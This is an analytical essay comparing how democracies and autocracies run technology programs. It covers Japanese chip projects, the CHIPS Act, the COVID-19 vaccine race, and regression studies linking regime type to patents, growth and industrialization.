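In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival electronics companies into a four-year project on large-scale memory chips. The companies feared that IBM's next computers would use far better chips than theirs. The government paid about two-fifths of the cost, and the companies the rest. About a hundred of their researchers shared a laboratory, where they worked on problems common to all five companies, such as printing finer circuits and making purer silicon. Each company designed its own chips and competed with the others to sell them. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard reported that memory chips from its Japanese suppliers failed far less often than those from its American ones. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market for memory chips, and Intel had left it.

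The ministry's next big computing project, the Fifth Generation, did much worse. It began in 1982 and aimed to build machines that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Its planners relied on computers that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. Over ten years the government spent about $400 million. Researchers built working machines, but cheaper general-purpose computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy special ones, and the logical approach did not produce the abilities the planners had promised. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

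The same ministry in a democracy ran both projects only a few years apart, so neither regime type nor state capacity can explain the difference. The memory chip project had a target that everyone understood. In the other project, nobody knew how to build a thinking machine, and the planners chose one approach for the whole country, as Qian and Xu would expect from a single funder.

The United States returned to large subsidies for chip manufacturing in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act. The Act provided $39 billion for factories, about $13 billion for research and other purposes, and a tax credit for companies that built new plants. Blaugher and colleagues calculate that China's state-led investment was about three times the money the Act set aside, but the comparison includes Chinese spending since 2014 and leaves out the American tax credit. The Commerce Department hoped that by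 2030 the United States would make a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips, up from almost none in 2022.

American officials completed their first factory award in September 2024, 25 months after the law passed. China set up its Big Fund three months after publishing its chip plan, according to Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*, though creating a fund takes less work than vetting a factory. The slower American process did protect some public money. Wolfspeed, an American company that makes chips for electric cars, signed a preliminary agreement for $750 million in October 2024 and filed for bankruptcy the following June, before receiving the grant.

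The results so far are mixed. The Taiwanese company TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, although it had announced the factory before the Act passed. Intel, which won the largest award, has postponed its Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or later. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants not yet paid to Intel into a government stake of about 10%. The US government, like China's, now owns part of its leading domestic chipmaker and may find it equally hard to let that company fail.

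### What separates the successes from the failures

State technology programs in both China and democracies do better when the target is known. China did well with trains and solar panels, whose basic designs came from abroad, and poorly with new materials, where progress depends on discoveries nobody can schedule. Passenger jets are a partial exception, because the target is known but a few companies closely guard the knowledge of how to build them. Pharmaceuticals are an exception in the other direction. Inventing drugs is uncertain, yet China's industry grew after 2015, partly because Beijing sped up drug approvals and foreign-trained scientists came home. Government officials therefore did not have to guess which molecules would work.

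Competition among companies matters too. Japan's memory chip makers and China's carmakers shared public support but competed for customers, while Concorde and China's C919 passenger jet each had a single state-backed builder. But China's train industry kept growing after Beijing merged its two big train makers into CRRC in 2015, though it had already learned the technology by then.

Foreign sales are a test of industrial programs that governments cannot easily rig. South Korea used this test in the 1960s and 1970s by supporting companies only as long as they sold abroad, a policy economists call export discipline. Japanese memory chips and Chinese electric cars succeeded in foreign markets. Concorde did not, and China's C919 airliner has not yet. Only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders for the C919, and European regulators do not expect to certify it before 2028. It also still depends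 on foreign engines, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026). Foreign sales are a less reliable measure when a country has a large home market. Chinese high-speed trains, for example, work well even though few foreigners buy them.

A government's ability to end a technology program is only loosely related to regime type. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program, while Britain could not withdraw from Concorde. In China, local governments cut off support for machine-tool makers when robots became the new priority, and many of the companies went bankrupt. The companies faced a hard budget constraint, but officials withdrew support because their priorities had changed, not because of evidence about which companies were performing well.

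None of these conditions requires an autocracy or a democracy. China's particular strength was spending so much, for so long, in so many industries at once. Part of that comes from its size, since only a huge country can spend so much or offer foreign companies such a tempting market in exchange for their technology. Part may come from one-party rule. Democratic Japan also pursued long industrial plans after the war, but the same party won almost every national election there from 1955 to 1993.

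### Smart authoritarianism and its critics

Lind's book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) gives the fullest argument that China's form of rule is compatible with this record. In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), she explains how the Chinese Communist Party tried to escape Huntington's dilemma between control and innovation. The party invested in education and let students, scientists and businesspeople travel. It kept the economy stable enough to attract foreign investors, who brought technology. It also tolerated private companies, private media and some civic groups under its supervision, partly because they told officials about problems. This last point directly answers Popper, who thought authoritarian rulers would cut themselves off from complaints.

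She distinguishes invention, which starts from new science, from process innovation, which makes an existing product cheaper, faster or more useful. She thinks China is weaker at invention but excels at process innovation, which Western observers tend to overlook. The results of Made in China 2025 mostly fit this view. Blaugher and colleagues found that China did best where companies improve their products on the factory floor and worst where progress depends on basic research. But one would expect process innovation from any country that is catching up, so this pattern does not show that autocracy is the cause. China's recent success with new drugs suggests that its weakness in invention may not last.

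In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a book review, Bequelin (2026) doubts that autocracy deserves the credit for China's modernization. China opened its economy just as world trade was expanding, and it had an enormous home market and a large diaspora of entrepreneurs. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan modernized in similar ways under very different governments. Bequelin thinks authoritarian rule mattered most by supplying city factories with rural workers who had fewer rights than other residents and could not organize.

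The comparison with other Asian economies is strong, but South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships when their rapid growth began and became democracies only in the late 1980s and 1990s. They don't show that a poor democracy could have started the same growth, only that a country can keep advancing after it gives up autocracy. Samsung took the lead in memory chips, and TSMC became the world's most advanced chipmaker, after their countries had begun to democratize. Postwar Japan is better evidence for Bequelin's argument, because it caught up with the West under elected governments.

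Bequelin also questions whether Chinese repression has become milder. The United Nations has concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Bequelin cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the state now uses surveillance to stop dissent before it reaches the streets. If that is right, the lack of visible violence reflects a very capable police state, and weaker autocracies will find Lind's model hard to copy. Engineers may also censor themselves as thoroughly under quiet surveillance as under open threats, although China's industrial record suggests that most technical work has continued despite this.

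The hardest case for Lind is the campaign against China's technology companies that began in 2020, when regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public. Lind accepts that the crackdown destroyed a great deal of wealth, but replies that a smart authoritarian gives up some growth to stay in power and alternates between tightening and loosening control. As evidence, she notes that Beijing has eased up considerably since 2023. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, she said that people who call Xi's policies stupid assume he is trying to maximize growth.

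The reply is reasonable, but it makes her theory hard to test, because if tightening and loosening both count as smart, almost any policy short of economic collapse fits. A clearer test would be whether the party reverses course when repression begins to damage technologies it needs. By that test, the easing since 2023 supports her theory, but the companies waited about three years for it and had no court or election through which to force it sooner.

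## The COVID-19 vaccine race as a natural experiment

China's chip funds and the American CHIPS Act began eight years apart and served different needs, so comparing them provides limited evidence about regimes. The race for a COVID-19 vaccine provides a closer comparison. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, so researchers everywhere could start from the same information. Governments of every kind wanted the same product at the same time. Large trials in which some volunteers received a placebo also measured how well each of the leading vaccines worked.

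In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than researchers subject different groups to a comparable test. The vaccine race was only roughly a natural experiment, because democracy was not randomly assigned among the competing countries, which also differed in wealth, drug industries and numbers of infections.

### Who came first

The vaccines use three main methods. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines contain mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body's cells make a protein found on the coronavirus. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine and Russia's Sputnik V use a harmless cold virus to carry similar instructions. China's main vaccines contain killed coronavirus.

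| Vaccine | First human trial | First authorization | Evidence at the time | Efficacy in large trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech (US, Germany) | April 2020 | December 2, 2020, in Britain | Trial of about 43,500 people | 95% |
| Moderna (US) | March 2020 | December 18, 2020, in the US | Trial of about 30,000 people | 94% |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca (Britain) | April 2020 | December 30, 2020, in Britain | Interim results of large trials | 70% |
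| Sputnik V (Russia) | June 2020 | August 11, 2020 | 76 people, no placebo | 92% |
| Sinopharm, Beijing (China) | April 2020 | July 2020 for selected groups, December 30 for the public | Several hundred people in July, interim results of a large trial by December | 78% |
| CoronaVac (China) | April 2020 | July 2020 for selected groups, February 2021 for the public | Several hundred people in July, large trials abroad by February | About 50% in Brazil, 83.5% in Turkey |

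China was the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine, as the Russian researcher Vasiliy Vlassov (2021) points out in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race*. It authorized a vaccine made by CanSino for its soldiers in June 2020. That August, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had approved what he called the world's first COVID-19 vaccine.

Authorization dates mostly reflect how much evidence each government required. The date of the first efficacy result from a large placebo-controlled trial is a fairer measure of speed. Pfizer and BioNTech reported theirs on November 9, based on 94 cases of illness. Sputnik V's developers followed two days later with 20 cases. Moderna and AstraZeneca reported results later that month, and the first figures for Sinopharm and CoronaVac came in December. By this measure, all six vaccines finished within about seven weeks of each other,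 with the democracies slightly ahead.

China had started its large trials sooner. Sinopharm began enrolling volunteers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on July 16, according to *Effect of 2 Inactivated SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* (2021), eleven days before Pfizer's trial began. But China had nearly eliminated the virus at home, so its companies had to run their trials in countries where it was still spreading. Pfizer put most of its trial sites in the United States, where enough volunteers soon fell ill to show whether the vaccine worked. The United States was fast partly because it had failed to contain the epidemic.

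### Why efficacy figures are hard to compare

A vaccine's efficacy is the share of illness it prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness among the vaccinated ÷ rate of illness in the placebo group)

In Pfizer's trial, 8 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of almost the same size, so efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The result depends on what counts as illness, who volunteers, how long researchers follow them and which variants are spreading.

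Reported efficacy for CoronaVac, made by the private Chinese company Sinovac, varied widely between trials. Turkish researchers first reported 91.25%, from data on only 1,322 people, according to the Inquirer's *What's behind varying efficacy data for Sinovac's COVID vaccine?* (2021). Indonesia reported 65%. CIDRAP's *China's CoronaVac vaccine shows good efficacy in 2 studies* gives a later figure of 83.5% from the full Turkish trial, in adults under 60. The Brazilian trial found about 50%, but it tested health workers, who were often exposed to the virus, and counted very mild illness. None of its vaccinated volunteers needed hospital treatment. AstraZeneca's 70% combines 62% for the intended doses and 90% for a group that got a half dose first because of a measurement error.

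Statisticians can compare two vaccines indirectly by dividing one relative risk by the other. *The guiding principles for populational COVID-19 vaccine selection* reports such a calculation for Hong Kong, which offered both the BioNTech vaccine and CoronaVac. Based on CoronaVac's Brazilian trial, people given the BioNTech vaccine had about a tenth of the risk of illness of those given CoronaVac (0.05 ÷ 0.5). Using the Turkish trial instead would give nearly a third (0.05 ÷ 0.165). The BioNTech vaccine does better in both comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which CoronaVac trial is used.

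Hong Kong later provided a more direct test, because it was using both vaccines when the Omicron variant struck in early 2022. Among people aged 60 and over, two doses of the BioNTech vaccine prevented about 89% of severe illness and death, compared with about 70% for two doses of CoronaVac. Three doses of either vaccine prevented about 98%.

Sputnik V's figure raises a different doubt, about whether the data are right. Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021), in *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V ... trial*, complained that the Russian investigators had not published the full trial plan and had changed the main outcome measure without explanation after the trial began. A "security department" was among those that had to approve requests for the data. Reported efficacy was also oddly uniform, between 90.0% and 92.7% in all five age groups. According to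 a later analysis covered by Chemistry World, fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials would give such even results.

Sputnik V probably worked. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* (Mikule, Reissaar and colleagues, 2021) cites data on more than 2.8 million doses in Argentina and San Marino that suggest the vaccine was safe and effective. But a government that keeps trial data secret can hide failures, so the exact figure of 92% efficacy is hard to rely on.

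### Financial risk and safety risk

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the defense and health departments, on May 15, 2020. *Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes how the program saved time. A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and begins large-scale production last, because a vaccine may fail at any stage. Under Warp Speed, companies overlapped the stages and made doses while trials were still running. One company took three weeks instead of about six months to review its data and move to the final stage.

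Taxpayers bore much of the risk of failure. By the end of 2020, the U.S. government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines and backed six of them, which used three different technologies. As with the Manhattan Project, it funded several approaches at once because it feared delay more than waste. Some of the money bought little. ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) lists $3.3 billion in funding for the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines, which American regulators never authorized. Pfizer's vaccine, the first of the six to succeed, was also the one the government directed least, because the $1.95 billion it committed to Pfizer paid only for doses, though Pfizer did know it had a buyer.

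Safety risk is different because it falls on the people who receive the injection. If none of *n* people in a trial has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For the 76 volunteers behind Russia's registration, that upper limit is about 1 in 25. Pfizer had followed nearly 19,000 vaccinated people for a median of two months, so for any reaction that none of them had, the upper limit is about 1 in 6,000.

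Russia's small trial had other gaps. According to Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and immunogenicity of an rAd26 and rAd5 vector-based ... vaccine*, only 40 of the 76 participants received both parts of the vaccine, and all of them spent the first 28 days in the hospital. The trial could hardly show whether the vaccine made a later infection worse, as a few experimental vaccines against other viruses had done.

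Warp Speed took some safety risks too. At least half of its companies first injected people before finishing certain animal studies, but those people were trial volunteers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective in a large trial before letting anyone else have it.

Russia took on far more safety risk by registering its vaccine early but gained little time. The early date was more useful for propaganda than for public health. Live Science reported that the registration certificate covered only small groups, such as health workers, and ruled out wide use before January 2021. Factories made just 2 million two-dose kits in 2020, partly because the second dose was hard to produce. According to Mikule and colleagues, mass vaccination began on January 18, 2021, five weeks after the first American vaccinations.

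China moved more cautiously than Russia but still began vaccinating people well before the evidence supported it. *Willingness to receive future COVID-19 vaccines following the COVID-19 epidemic in Shanghai* reports that China began giving vaccines to groups such as medical and border staff on July 22, 2020, and that an official disclosed this a month later. By the end of November, health workers had given more than 1.5 million doses, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in BRICS*. Most people in China then had little chance of catching the virus, so they had less to gain from an unproven vaccine than Americans or Brazilians did.

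There is a case for taking safety risks in a pandemic. By December 2020 COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, and an earlier authorization would have saved some of them. But nobody knew in August which vaccines would work. The German company CureVac had a promising mRNA vaccine, and the German government had bought 23% of the company for €300 million. In June 2021 the vaccine's large trial showed an efficacy of only about 48%. Germany lost money on CureVac, but a country that had started giving people the vaccine in August 2020, based on early results, would have left them poorly protected.

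The United States kept its trial requirement although President Trump wanted it loosened and hoped for a vaccine before the November election. In September 2020 nine drug companies pledged to wait for large trials, and in October the FDA published a demand for a median of two months' safety data despite White House objections. The FDA had been less strict in March, when it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump promoted, on thin evidence. It withdrew the authorization in June.

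Russian regulators were less independent. The government approved a second Russian vaccine, EpiVacCorona, before a large trial. Vlassov notes that the head of the national consumer health agency is among the holders named on its patent. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a second screener with a stake in the first screener's project adds little.

Elections alone do not guarantee such caution. In January 2021, India authorized its home-grown vaccine, Covaxin, before its large trial had produced any efficacy results. India had competitive elections, though some scholars no longer called it a democracy. The vaccine later proved about 78% effective.

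### China's late mRNA vaccine

A Chinese mRNA vaccine, developed by the company Abogen and military researchers, entered human trials in June 2020, a few months after Moderna's. Indonesia authorized it in September 2022, when China had still not done so. China first approved a domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, when it authorized one from CSPC Pharmaceutical for emergency use. This was more than two years after Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and three months after China abandoned its strict controls and let the virus spread.

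China could have bought BioNTech's vaccine much earlier. The Shanghai company Fosun acquired the rights to sell it in China in March 2020, and Hong Kong and Macau began using it in early 2021. Mainland regulators never approved it for the general public, though in December 2022 they allowed doses in for German citizens living on the mainland.

American officials blamed pride, and Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said that Xi was unwilling to accept a better vaccine from the West. Industrial policy is another possible explanation. China reportedly wanted Moderna to hand over its technology, as foreign train makers had done, and the talks collapsed when Moderna refused. Chinese officials said that their own vaccines were safe, effective and plentiful.

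The Hong Kong data partly support the official position, since three doses of CoronaVac protected older people about as well as three of BioNTech's. But in November 2022 only about 40% of mainlanders over 80 had received a third dose. Hong Kong had offered the BioNTech vaccine for a year and still suffered one of the world's highest COVID-19 death rates in March 2022, mainly because many of its oldest residents were unvaccinated. Importing the BioNTech vaccine to the mainland would have helped, but a stronger campaign to vaccinate the elderly would probably have saved more lives.

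China's refusal to import the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine still looks like a political decision. Britain used its own AstraZeneca vaccine widely at first, then chose mRNA vaccines for most booster doses in 2021, when the evidence favored them. Such a switch is harder for a government that has presented its vaccine as proof of its system's superiority. But Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, which are also autocracies, readily bought the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Great-power rivalry, or Xi's personal commitment to Chinese vaccines, explains China's refusal better than autocracy in general does.

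### Science, industry and trust

Most countries built on what their scientists already knew. BioNTech and Moderna had worked on mRNA for about a decade, and American government scientists had learned from another coronavirus, MERS, how to stabilize the protein that the vaccines target. Russia's Gamaleya institute based its COVID-19 vaccine on the same kind of cold viruses it had used in its Ebola and MERS vaccines. CoronaVac relied on one of the oldest methods, which Jonas Salk used against polio in the 1950s (Zimmer and Londoño, 2020).

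Prior scientific work also explains results in countries that don't fit a theory based on regime type. Japan, a rich democracy, approved its first home-grown COVID-19 vaccine in August 2023, after China had approved its first mRNA vaccine. Cuba, a poor autocracy with a long-established biotechnology industry, authorized its own Abdala vaccine in July 2021 after reporting 92% efficacy in a large trial.

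Industry mattered more once a vaccine existed. BioNTech was too small to run a worldwide trial or supply the world, and Pfizer did much of both. Even with rich companies and $13 billion, Warp Speed fell far behind its goal of 300 million doses. GAO found that manufacturers had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. China's established manufacturers did very well at this stage, and people in China had received more than 3.4 billion doses by October 2022.

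Public trust varied as much between the two autocracies as between them and the democracies. In a 19-country survey that Mikule and colleagues cite, 89% of respondents in China said they would take a proven vaccine, against 55% in Russia. By July 21, 2021, only 15% of Russians were fully vaccinated, even though Moscow had more doses that spring than people willing to take them. Mikule and colleagues suggest that the rushed approval of Sputnik V may have played a part. But the survey took place in June 2020, two months before that approval, so Russians were already unusually wary of a COVID-19 vaccine.

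## Statistical studies of regime type and innovation

The vaccine race involved about a dozen countries and lasted little more than a year. Economists and political scientists have also compared more than a hundred countries over several decades, mostly by counting patents. No single success or failure can decide the result in a sample that large, but the studies still disagree about whether democracy helps innovation.

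A comparison of 77 countries published by the London School of Economics (LSE) found that more democratic countries filed more patent applications per million people in 2020, on average. India and Indonesia filed fewer than their level of democracy would predict, while China and Vietnam filed far more. This single-year comparison cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth.

### Comparing countries with themselves

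To get better evidence of whether democracy affects innovation, researchers follow the same countries over time. They build a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year, and run a regression on it. The regression estimates how patents vary with democracy among rows with similar income, population and other recorded characteristics. Many researchers also add a "fixed effect" for each country, a constant that accounts for whatever stays the same about it, such as its location. The estimate then depends on how patenting changed when countries became more or less democratic.

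Difference-in-differences applies the same idea to a before-and-after comparison:

effect = (change in countries that became democracies) − (change in countries that did not)

Suppose a country goes from 10 patents per million people to 16 after becoming a democracy, while similar autocracies go from 8 to 12 over the same years. The estimated effect of democracy is 6 − 4 = 2 patents per million people. This is right only if the country would otherwise have followed the same trend as the autocracies, which is often doubtful. South Korea became a democracy in 1987, when its electronics companies were already expanding their research quickly, so the estimated effect may include a rise that was coming anyway. Several East European countries became democracies just as their planned economies collapsed, so their estimates may include a fall in research that had other causes.

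China and the United States contribute almost nothing to fixed-effects estimates of democracy's effect, because neither great power changed its form of government much in the decades these studies cover. The estimates come mainly from countries that did change, such as South Korea, Poland and Brazil.

### What patents do and do not measure

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for about twenty years, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Patents suit large comparisons because governments have kept dated records of them for generations. Researchers also count how often later patents cite an earlier one, as a rough sign of its importance. Some calculate an originality score, which is higher when a patent draws on work from many fields.

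Patent counts leave out the many inventions that companies keep secret and the bomb designs that governments do not publish. Patents also vary enormously in value, and some patent offices grant them more easily than others. The data in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) show how much the choice of office matters. Chinese residents filed 1,393,815 patent applications at home in 2018, the highest yearly figure in the data. Inventors from any one foreign country received at most 56,005 American patents in a year.

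China's patent total is enormous partly because its local governments long paid companies and universities to file, which encouraged weak applications. Guan, a legal scholar who studies China's state-coordinated patent system, warns that badly used state support can distort the patent record instead of encouraging invention. Seo and Lee prefer American patents because one office judges every country's inventors by the same standard, though this choice still favors inventions meant for the American market.

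### Five studies of democracy and innovation

Researchers in this field usually test what they call the Popper hypothesis, that democracy promotes innovation. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, used difference-in-differences on 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They confirmed that democracies innovate more than autocracies, but found that becoming a democracy had no direct positive effect on a country's number of patents, on how often later patents cited them, or on their originality.

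By contrast, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, found that democracy had a positive effect on innovation in 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. They counted trademark applications as well as patent applications, and used the generalized method of moments (GMM), which uses a country's earlier figures to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of innovation for a cause. Seo and Lee also found a positive effect in 101 countries between 1997 and 2018.

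Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, found no significant relationship between democracy and innovation in 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020, using ordinary regression, fixed effects and GMM. They measured innovation with part of the Global Innovation Index rather than patents. This score combines technical results with creative ones such as online content.

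Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, asked whether democracy might work indirectly. Popper had given two reasons for expecting it to help, which were economic freedom and open criticism. Using 1,278 yearly observations from 121 countries, they measured pro-market institutions, such as secure property rights, separately from how freely people can find and exchange information. For each of the two, the calculation has this form:

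indirect effect = (effect of democracy on the condition) × (effect of the condition on innovation)

Democracy affected innovation mainly through free information and much less through markets. The two do not always occur together. Singapore, for example, has some of the world's most market-friendly institutions but heavy censorship. The result is less certain than an experimental one because countries with free elections usually also have a freer press, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affected innovation. If the result is right, a democracy that keeps a research program strictly secret loses much of its usual advantage.

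| Study | Countries and years | Measure of innovation | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, 1964–2010 | American patents, their citations and originality | No direct positive effect |
| Wang and colleagues | 132, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Positive |
| Seo and Lee | 101, 1997–2018 | American patents, checked against applications at home | Positive, but the size varies |
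| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing countries, 2013–2020 | Global Innovation Index output score | None found |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121 countries | National innovation | Indirect, mainly through free information |

### Why the results differ

The largest source of disagreement is probably whether a study compares countries with one another or with their own past. Seo and Lee did both, using a Poisson model, which suits counts such as patents, and holding income, population, trade and research spending constant. A coefficient *b* in this model means that democracy multiplies the expected number of patents by e^*b*. Comparing countries with one another gave *b* = 0.388, or about 47% more patents for a democracy. Adding fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past, reduced *b* to 0.059, or about 6% more. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from lasting differences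 between countries, which may be unrelated to regime type.

That comparison used a yes-or-no measure of democracy. When Seo and Lee instead used Polity, a score that runs from −10 for the harshest autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, fixed effects hardly changed the estimate. A ten-point rise in the score went with about 28% more patents, compared with an effect of 6% when they used the yes-or-no measure on the same patents.

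A yes-or-no measure of democracy cannot show that a country is partly democratic. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, point out that most of the evidence linking democracy to higher income rests on such measures. They find that hybrid regimes, which fall between democracy and autocracy, incur an economic cost. An autocracy that holds its first real elections might therefore do worse for a time before improving, and a study that ended too early would capture only the decline.

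Ahmed and colleagues studied only eight years, which may be too short a period to show any effect. Few countries change their political system much in that time, and new institutions need longer to produce inventions.

Seo and Lee object that Wang and colleagues counted patent applications from foreigners, who often file in a country because they want to sell there, so a country with a large market can look inventive. They also argue that Gao and colleagues used methods designed for smoothly varying quantities, which fit patent counts badly. Many countries receive no American patents in a given year, and a common method based on logarithms has to drop those observations. In Seo and Lee's own data, that removes 249 of 1,600 observations, mostly from poor countries. The Poisson model keeps the zeros but assumes that counts stay close to their expected values. Patent counts usually vary more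 than that, so the true margin of error may be wider than the one reported.

Seo and Lee also held research spending constant. Like correcting for wealth, this may leave out part of democracy's effect, if democracies invent more partly because they spend more on research.

Stability may matter more than whether a country is democratic or authoritarian. According to Seo and Lee, a 2005 study of 32 Latin American countries by Waguespack, Birnir and Schroeder found that political systems of every type had more patent applications the longer they lasted. The study also found more applications under proportional representation, where more parties can veto a change of policy, but Seo and Lee found more innovation under majority rule. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether vetoes help or hurt innovation, as it is on democracy.

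### Productivity and a dictator's survival

Patents are only one way to look for technological progress. Economists also infer it from growth in total factor productivity. In the standard calculation, where labor typically receives about two-thirds of national income and capital one-third:

productivity growth = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × labor growth

If output grows by 5%, capital by 6% and labor by 2%, with capital weighted at one third and labor at two thirds, productivity grows by 5 − 2 − 1.3 = 1.7%. This measure captures the effects of unpatented inventions and the adoption of foreign ones. But because it is a remainder, it also includes every error in the other figures and anything else that makes an economy more efficient, such as better roads or the end of a civil war.

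Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, describes much the same dilemma between control and innovation that Lind thinks China has found a way around. He argues that a dictator will restrict civil liberties and information to stay in power, even though this makes the country poorer and leaves him less to consume. He tested this on a worldwide dataset that goes back to the early 19th century for some countries, and found that democracy raised both technology-driven growth and overall growth. The result held when he compared countries with their own past and allowed for the possibility that growth had caused democracy.

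Tang and Tang (2018), in *Democracy's Unique Advantage in Promoting Economic Growth*, agree that liberty helps innovation but think it matters only after a country reaches a certain level of income. They argue that every state needs obedience to keep order, and that obedience discourages people from proposing new methods and institutions. This does a poor country little harm, because it can grow by imitating others, but the harm increases as the country catches up and has to rely more on its own ideas. An autocrat can copy most of what helps a democracy grow, such as good schools, but cannot let people redesign institutions from below without endangering his rule.

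Their test covered 79 developing countries from 1970 to 2010. They had no good data on innovation in poor countries, many of which lacked a sound patent system until recently. They used political stability instead, on the reasoning that people who can reform their institutions have less cause to revolt and more reason to invest. Their regression lets the effect of democracy change with income:

stability = a + b₁ × democracy + b₂ × log(income) + b₃ × democracy × log(income) + other factors

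The estimate of b₁ was negative and that of b₃ was positive, so democracy lowered stability in the very poorest countries, those with incomes below $489 per person in 2005 dollars, and raised it elsewhere. By the paper's calculation, a full democracy and a full autocracy would grow equally fast at about $500 per person. At $8,000, the democracy would grow by 1.74% a year and the autocracy by 1.33%.

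Stability is a weak proxy for innovation, because stable countries can be backward and turbulent ones inventive. The growth figures also cover only democracy's effect through stability. In the same data, democracy held back investment more as countries grew richer. When Tang and Tang applied the same kind of regression directly to growth, the estimated benefit of democracy shrank as income rose and disappeared at around $1,500, the opposite of what their theory implies.

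Unlike Knutsen, who expects democracy to speed up technological change at every level of income, they expect it to do so only above a threshold. They also found no effect of democracy on productivity growth in the Penn World Table, a widely used economic dataset, so Knutsen's result may depend on the choice of productivity data. The threshold hardly matters for a race between great powers, because every country that could enter one passed $489 long ago. China passed it in about 1990 and then grew very fast for two decades under one-party rule. One country cannot refute an average, but predictions based on these studies would have been badly wrong about China's growth in those decades, which is a reason for caution in using them to predict what it will do next.

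### Academic freedom

If liberty helps innovation mainly by letting people criticize and exchange ideas, the effect should be strong in universities. In *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues compared 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. Countries with more academic freedom filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. The researchers took their measures of freedom from V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings of political systems, and their patent data from a European Patent Office database (*How Academic Freedom Underpins Innovation*).

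Academic freedom declined worldwide in the decade before Audretsch and colleagues wrote, especially in the most inventive countries. They estimate that the decline reduced patents worldwide by 4.0–6.7% and patent citations by 5.9–23.5%. The wide range for citations shows how uncertain such estimates are. Governments that restrict universities also tend to harm research in other ways, such as driving out skilled people, and the study cannot fully separate those effects from the effect of lost academic freedom.

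Yang and Liu (2020), in *The politics of academic innovation*, studied scholarly publications in 92 countries, including China and the United States. More democratic countries published more, and other scholars cited their work more often. Yang and Liu suggest that academic freedom is a crucial reason. China had already overtaken the United States in the number of scientific publications, so a regime can evidently restrict its scholars and still get a huge amount of work from them. The title of *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) suggests that China is ahead in established lines of research and that Western countries are better at starting new ones.

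A state can grant academic freedom selectively to scientists in a government program. Under Stalin, physicists had much more of it than biologists did, so a national average would have described neither group well.

### Heavy industry as an autocratic strength

Knutsen also coauthored the paper with the best statistical evidence of an advantage for autocracies. In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) argue that autocrats have more reason than elected leaders to build heavy industry and face fewer obstacles. Subsidies for particular industries reward the small groups that keep an autocrat in power. Railways and steelworks help him fight foreign enemies and move troops against domestic ones. He can also seize land and suppress unions when farmers or workers object.

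They tested this using railway freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of the economy, with some data going back to 1816. Because factories take years to build, they measured each country's accumulated experience of democracy instead of its present regime. They used country and year fixed effects and controlled for income and population.

By the study's estimates, if one of two similar autocracies became about as democratic as Britain was in the 1950s, the one that stayed autocratic would carry around 49% more railway freight about fifteen years later, and manufacturing would make up about 3 percentage points more of its economy. The estimate for energy consumption was even stronger, but the one for iron and steel was too uncertain to rely on. The main results held after controlling for the quality of the civil service and government ownership of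 the economy, which makes state capacity a less likely explanation. Democracies had higher public spending, so autocracies did not get these results by spending more overall.

Gerring and colleagues caution that more industry does not mean more growth. During the Great Leap Forward, for example, Mao's government had citizens melt down their pots and pans to make steel. Some of the measures of industry count energy use, so an inefficient factory scores higher than an efficient one.

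This is compatible with Knutsen's earlier result. An autocracy may build more factories while its productivity rises more slowly, which fairly describes the Soviet economy after the war. This pattern also suggests that regime type could help one part of a program and hinder another. In AI, an autocracy might be better at building power stations and data centers, which resembles heavy industry, but worse at finding new ways to train models.

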